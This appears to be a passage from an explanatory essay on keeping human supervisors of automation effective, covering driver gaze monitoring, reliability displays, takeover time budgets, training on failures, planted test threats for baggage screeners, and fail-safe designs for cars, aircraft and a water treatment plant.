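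A lockout gives drivers a reason to respond to reminders, because they lose a feature they wanted to use if they don't. It also puts an inattentive driver in full control, although that driver knows the car will no longer steer. Drivers may learn to respond just before the lockout, much as Tesla drivers in the month-long IIHS study learned the timing of the reminders. To find out whether lockouts help, researchers could enable them in a randomly chosen half of a fleet and compare where drivers in each half look over several months, including drivers who have never been locked out.

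Even perfect gaze tracking cannot show whether a driver will act. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues published three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation for about 30 minutes. The car in front then moved aside to reveal either a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the lane. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers (28 percent) in the conditions meant to keep them engaged hit the object while looking at it, including some who had been explicitly told about the system's limits.

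Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers saw the object but did not realize they had to act, because they expected the car to deal with it. In terms of situation awareness, they perceived the hazard but wrongly projected what the car would do. Monitoring drivers is still useful, since a driver looking at a phone may not see the hazard at all, but it cannot correct mistaken beliefs about what the automation can handle.

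### Showing people what the automation can handle

A reliability display is meant to correct those beliefs by showing how close the automation is to its limits. In 2013 Tove Helldin and colleagues tested one with 59 drivers in a simulated snowstorm. Drivers who could see the car's estimated ability to continue driving itself took over faster when necessary, trusted the car less, and spent more time looking away from the road. Looking away is sensible if the display is good, but it would leave drivers more exposed to any failure the display does not predict.

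Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, studied 40 drivers aged 39 to 65 over three weekly sessions in a simulator. The car steered itself except in sharp bends, thick fog, some traffic jams and places where the lane markings had worn away. Half the drivers had an ordinary display. The other half also saw a cloud that grew and turned from yellow to red as the automation approached a limit. When the car stopped steering itself, these drivers heard sounds and felt the steering wheel vibrate.

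The additional signals improved drivers' knowledge of what the automation could do, but had little effect on how they drove after it stopped steering. In fog, drivers with the extra signals stayed about 0.3 metres from the centre of the lane, compared with 0.43 metres for the others (p = .007). In bends and on roads without markings, both groups improved with practice and did not differ significantly, nor did they differ significantly in traffic jams. Because the drivers received the cloud, sounds and vibration together, it is unclear from the trial which of them helped in fog.

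Drivers may benefit more in fog because they can see a sharp bend coming but cannot easily tell when fog has become too thick for the car's sensors. If so, designers should concentrate on the limits that people cannot see for themselves.

A reliability display also depends on the machine detecting its own limits. The car in Monsaingeon and colleagues' study could use its speed and the radius of a bend to predict when it would stop steering. At the water treatment plant, the controller had no indication that the level sensor was stuck, so a reliability display based on that sensor would have shown no fault. Comparing the sensor with the two flow meters would have revealed the problem, and a computer can make that comparison every second, which is too tedious for a person to keep up.

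### Setting the time budget for each takeover

If the car knows that it will need the driver, it can also adjust how early it asks. Liang and colleagues propose calculating each time budget as

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The predicted time would depend on the driver and the traffic. The buffer would allow for errors in the prediction and leave time for the manoeuvre. In one cited experiment, which compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the researchers' limit.

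One difficulty is that the prediction depends on the budget it is supposed to determine, because people take longer when they have longer. Gold's drivers, who averaged 2.1 seconds with a 5-second budget, took about 0.4 seconds longer for each extra second. Suppose a designer wants a 4-second buffer, predicts a takeover time of 2.1 seconds and therefore allows 6.1 seconds. The average driver would then take about 2.5 seconds, leaving only 3.6. If B is the budget, and takeover time keeps rising at the same rate, the correct budget satisfies

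B = 2.1 + 0.4 × (B − 5) + 4

which gives B = 6.8 seconds, with an average takeover time of 2.8.

The buffer also has to cover drivers who are slower than predicted. The young drivers who had been reading took 3.6 seconds on average, but the slowest 5 percent would take more than 7. A 6-second buffer would make the budget 9.6 seconds, leaving those drivers less than 2.6 seconds for the manoeuvre. If the car could identify slow drivers in advance, it could give them more time without making everyone else wait. According to Liang and colleagues, researchers have validated pedal and steering sensors as predictors of takeover time across many studies, but the evidence for measures such as heart rate is still preliminary.

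Liang and colleagues expect outcomes to improve as the budget grows, reach a peak and then slowly get worse as the wait becomes inconvenient or the request starts to look like a false alarm. They inferred this curve from separate studies and have not measured it. They also leave open how a car should set the buffer when the outcome of the takeover is still unknown. Nobody has yet shown that adaptive budgets make takeovers safer than a longer fixed budget does. In an emergency the car may be unable to adapt the budget, because the distance at which it detects an obstacle limits how much time it can give.

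### Practising on failures

People may check automation more carefully if they have seen it fail. In 2008 Dietrich Manzey and two colleagues had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, all the participants were told that the aid could be wrong, and some also saw it make errors. Those who had seen errors later checked more of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, but they still did not check everything they needed to.

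The airline pilots' trouble with unexpected versions of familiar emergencies suggests that training on a fixed set of failures may mainly teach people to recognise that set. In a simulator experiment published in 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues trained some pilots with varied, unpredictable faults and others with a predictable series. The pilots trained with unpredictable faults coped better with a new, surprising one. Once an airline has a simulator, this training costs little more than the predictable kind. However, the experiment tested pilots soon after training, so it does not show whether the benefit would last through years without a failure.

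Airport baggage screeners practice spotting weapons while they work. Software occasionally inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray picture of a passenger's bag. The computer reveals that the image was a test as soon as the screener reports it, and also shows the screener when they have missed one.

In laboratory experiments, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in images resembling X-rayed bags. In 2005 they reported that people missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Later experiments found that people mostly became more reluctant to report a target rather than worse at seeing one, as signal detection theory predicts for rare events. Short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets when they became rare again.

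In 2013 Wolfe and colleagues reported a similar result for 125 newly trained US airport screeners. The screeners caught more of the rare threats after a block in which half the bags contained a threat and they received feedback than they had before it. The study had no comparison group that skipped this block, so ordinary practice may explain part of the improvement. Screeners also reported harmless bags more often, which means more searches and longer queues.

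Planted signals also let employers measure performance. Suppose a screener checks 1,000 bags a day, one bag in 100,000 contains a real weapon, and the software adds a fake one to every fiftieth bag. Over 100 working days, the screener's bags will contain about one real weapon and 2,000 fake ones. After ten days, the employer has 200 results. If the screener caught 160, the detection rate is 80 percent, give or take about 6 percentage points. Real weapons are too rare for such an estimate, and nobody would know about the ones the screener missed.

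Planting fake signals to test operators is harder in a control room. A fake reading could hide a real one, or lead an operator to close a valve that should be open. Operators who are used to tests may also assume that a real alarm is another test. Baggage screening largely avoids these problems because searching a harmless bag does little damage and the computer can reveal the test immediately. Reviewing an AI agent's code should largely avoid them too, because a company could insert a known error, see whether the reviewer catches it, and remove it before anyone uses the code. In both jobs, the planted threats or errors have to resemble real ones, or people will only get better at spotting the planted ones.

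### Designs that do not need a ready person

All these remedies still rely on someone to respond in time. The alternative is a machine that can reach a safe state by itself. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers cars that drive themselves on motorways, requires this if the driver ignores a takeover request. The car waits at least 10 seconds after the request, then slows to a stop with its hazard lights on, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s².

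At 28 metres a second, the car travels 280 metres in those 10 seconds and another 28²/(2 × 4) = 98 metres while braking, a total of 378 metres. That is further than the 250-metre range of a typical long-range radar, so the car cannot wait that long before braking for a sudden obstacle. The regulation therefore also requires the car to brake or swerve without waiting for the driver when a collision is imminent.

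Such a car has to recognise when it can no longer drive safely. It also needs enough working sensors, brakes, steering and electrical power to stop after part of the system has failed, which usually means backup parts and a higher price. Uber's test car would have failed the first requirement, since it did not recognise that Elaine Herzberg was crossing its path until it was too late.

The car also needs somewhere safe to stop, because other vehicles can hit a car that stops in a motorway lane, as both Fords did. Pulling over is usually safer, but only if the car correctly detects what is around it. In October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The taxi stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

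An aircraft cannot stop in flight, but designers can automate a particular escape manoeuvre. Some F-16 fighters have a system that compares the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain and pulls up if the pilot is about to hit the ground and has not reacted. The choice of manoeuvre is easy because climbing away is almost always right. No equivalent manoeuvre would have resolved the Air France crew's situation, in which the computer had lost the airspeed readings it needed.

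The water treatment plant can easily be made safe by closing the inlet valve. Its designers could wire the float switch to close the valve as well as sound an alarm. On the night of the failure, the valve would then have closed at 3:22 whatever the operator was doing. The float switch must not depend on the level sensor or the controller. A false trip would interrupt the supply until someone reset it.

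Someone also has to test the switch, because a broken one looks the same as a working one until the tank fills. If the switch breaks once in ten years and the plant tests it annually, a break goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the switch is out of order about 5 percent of the time. With the level sensor sticking 1.5 times a year, the tank would overflow about once in 13 years, or about once in 160 years if the plant tested the switch monthly. The plant still depends on a person, but that person has to do a short job on a known date rather than respond correctly within eight minutes at three in the morning.
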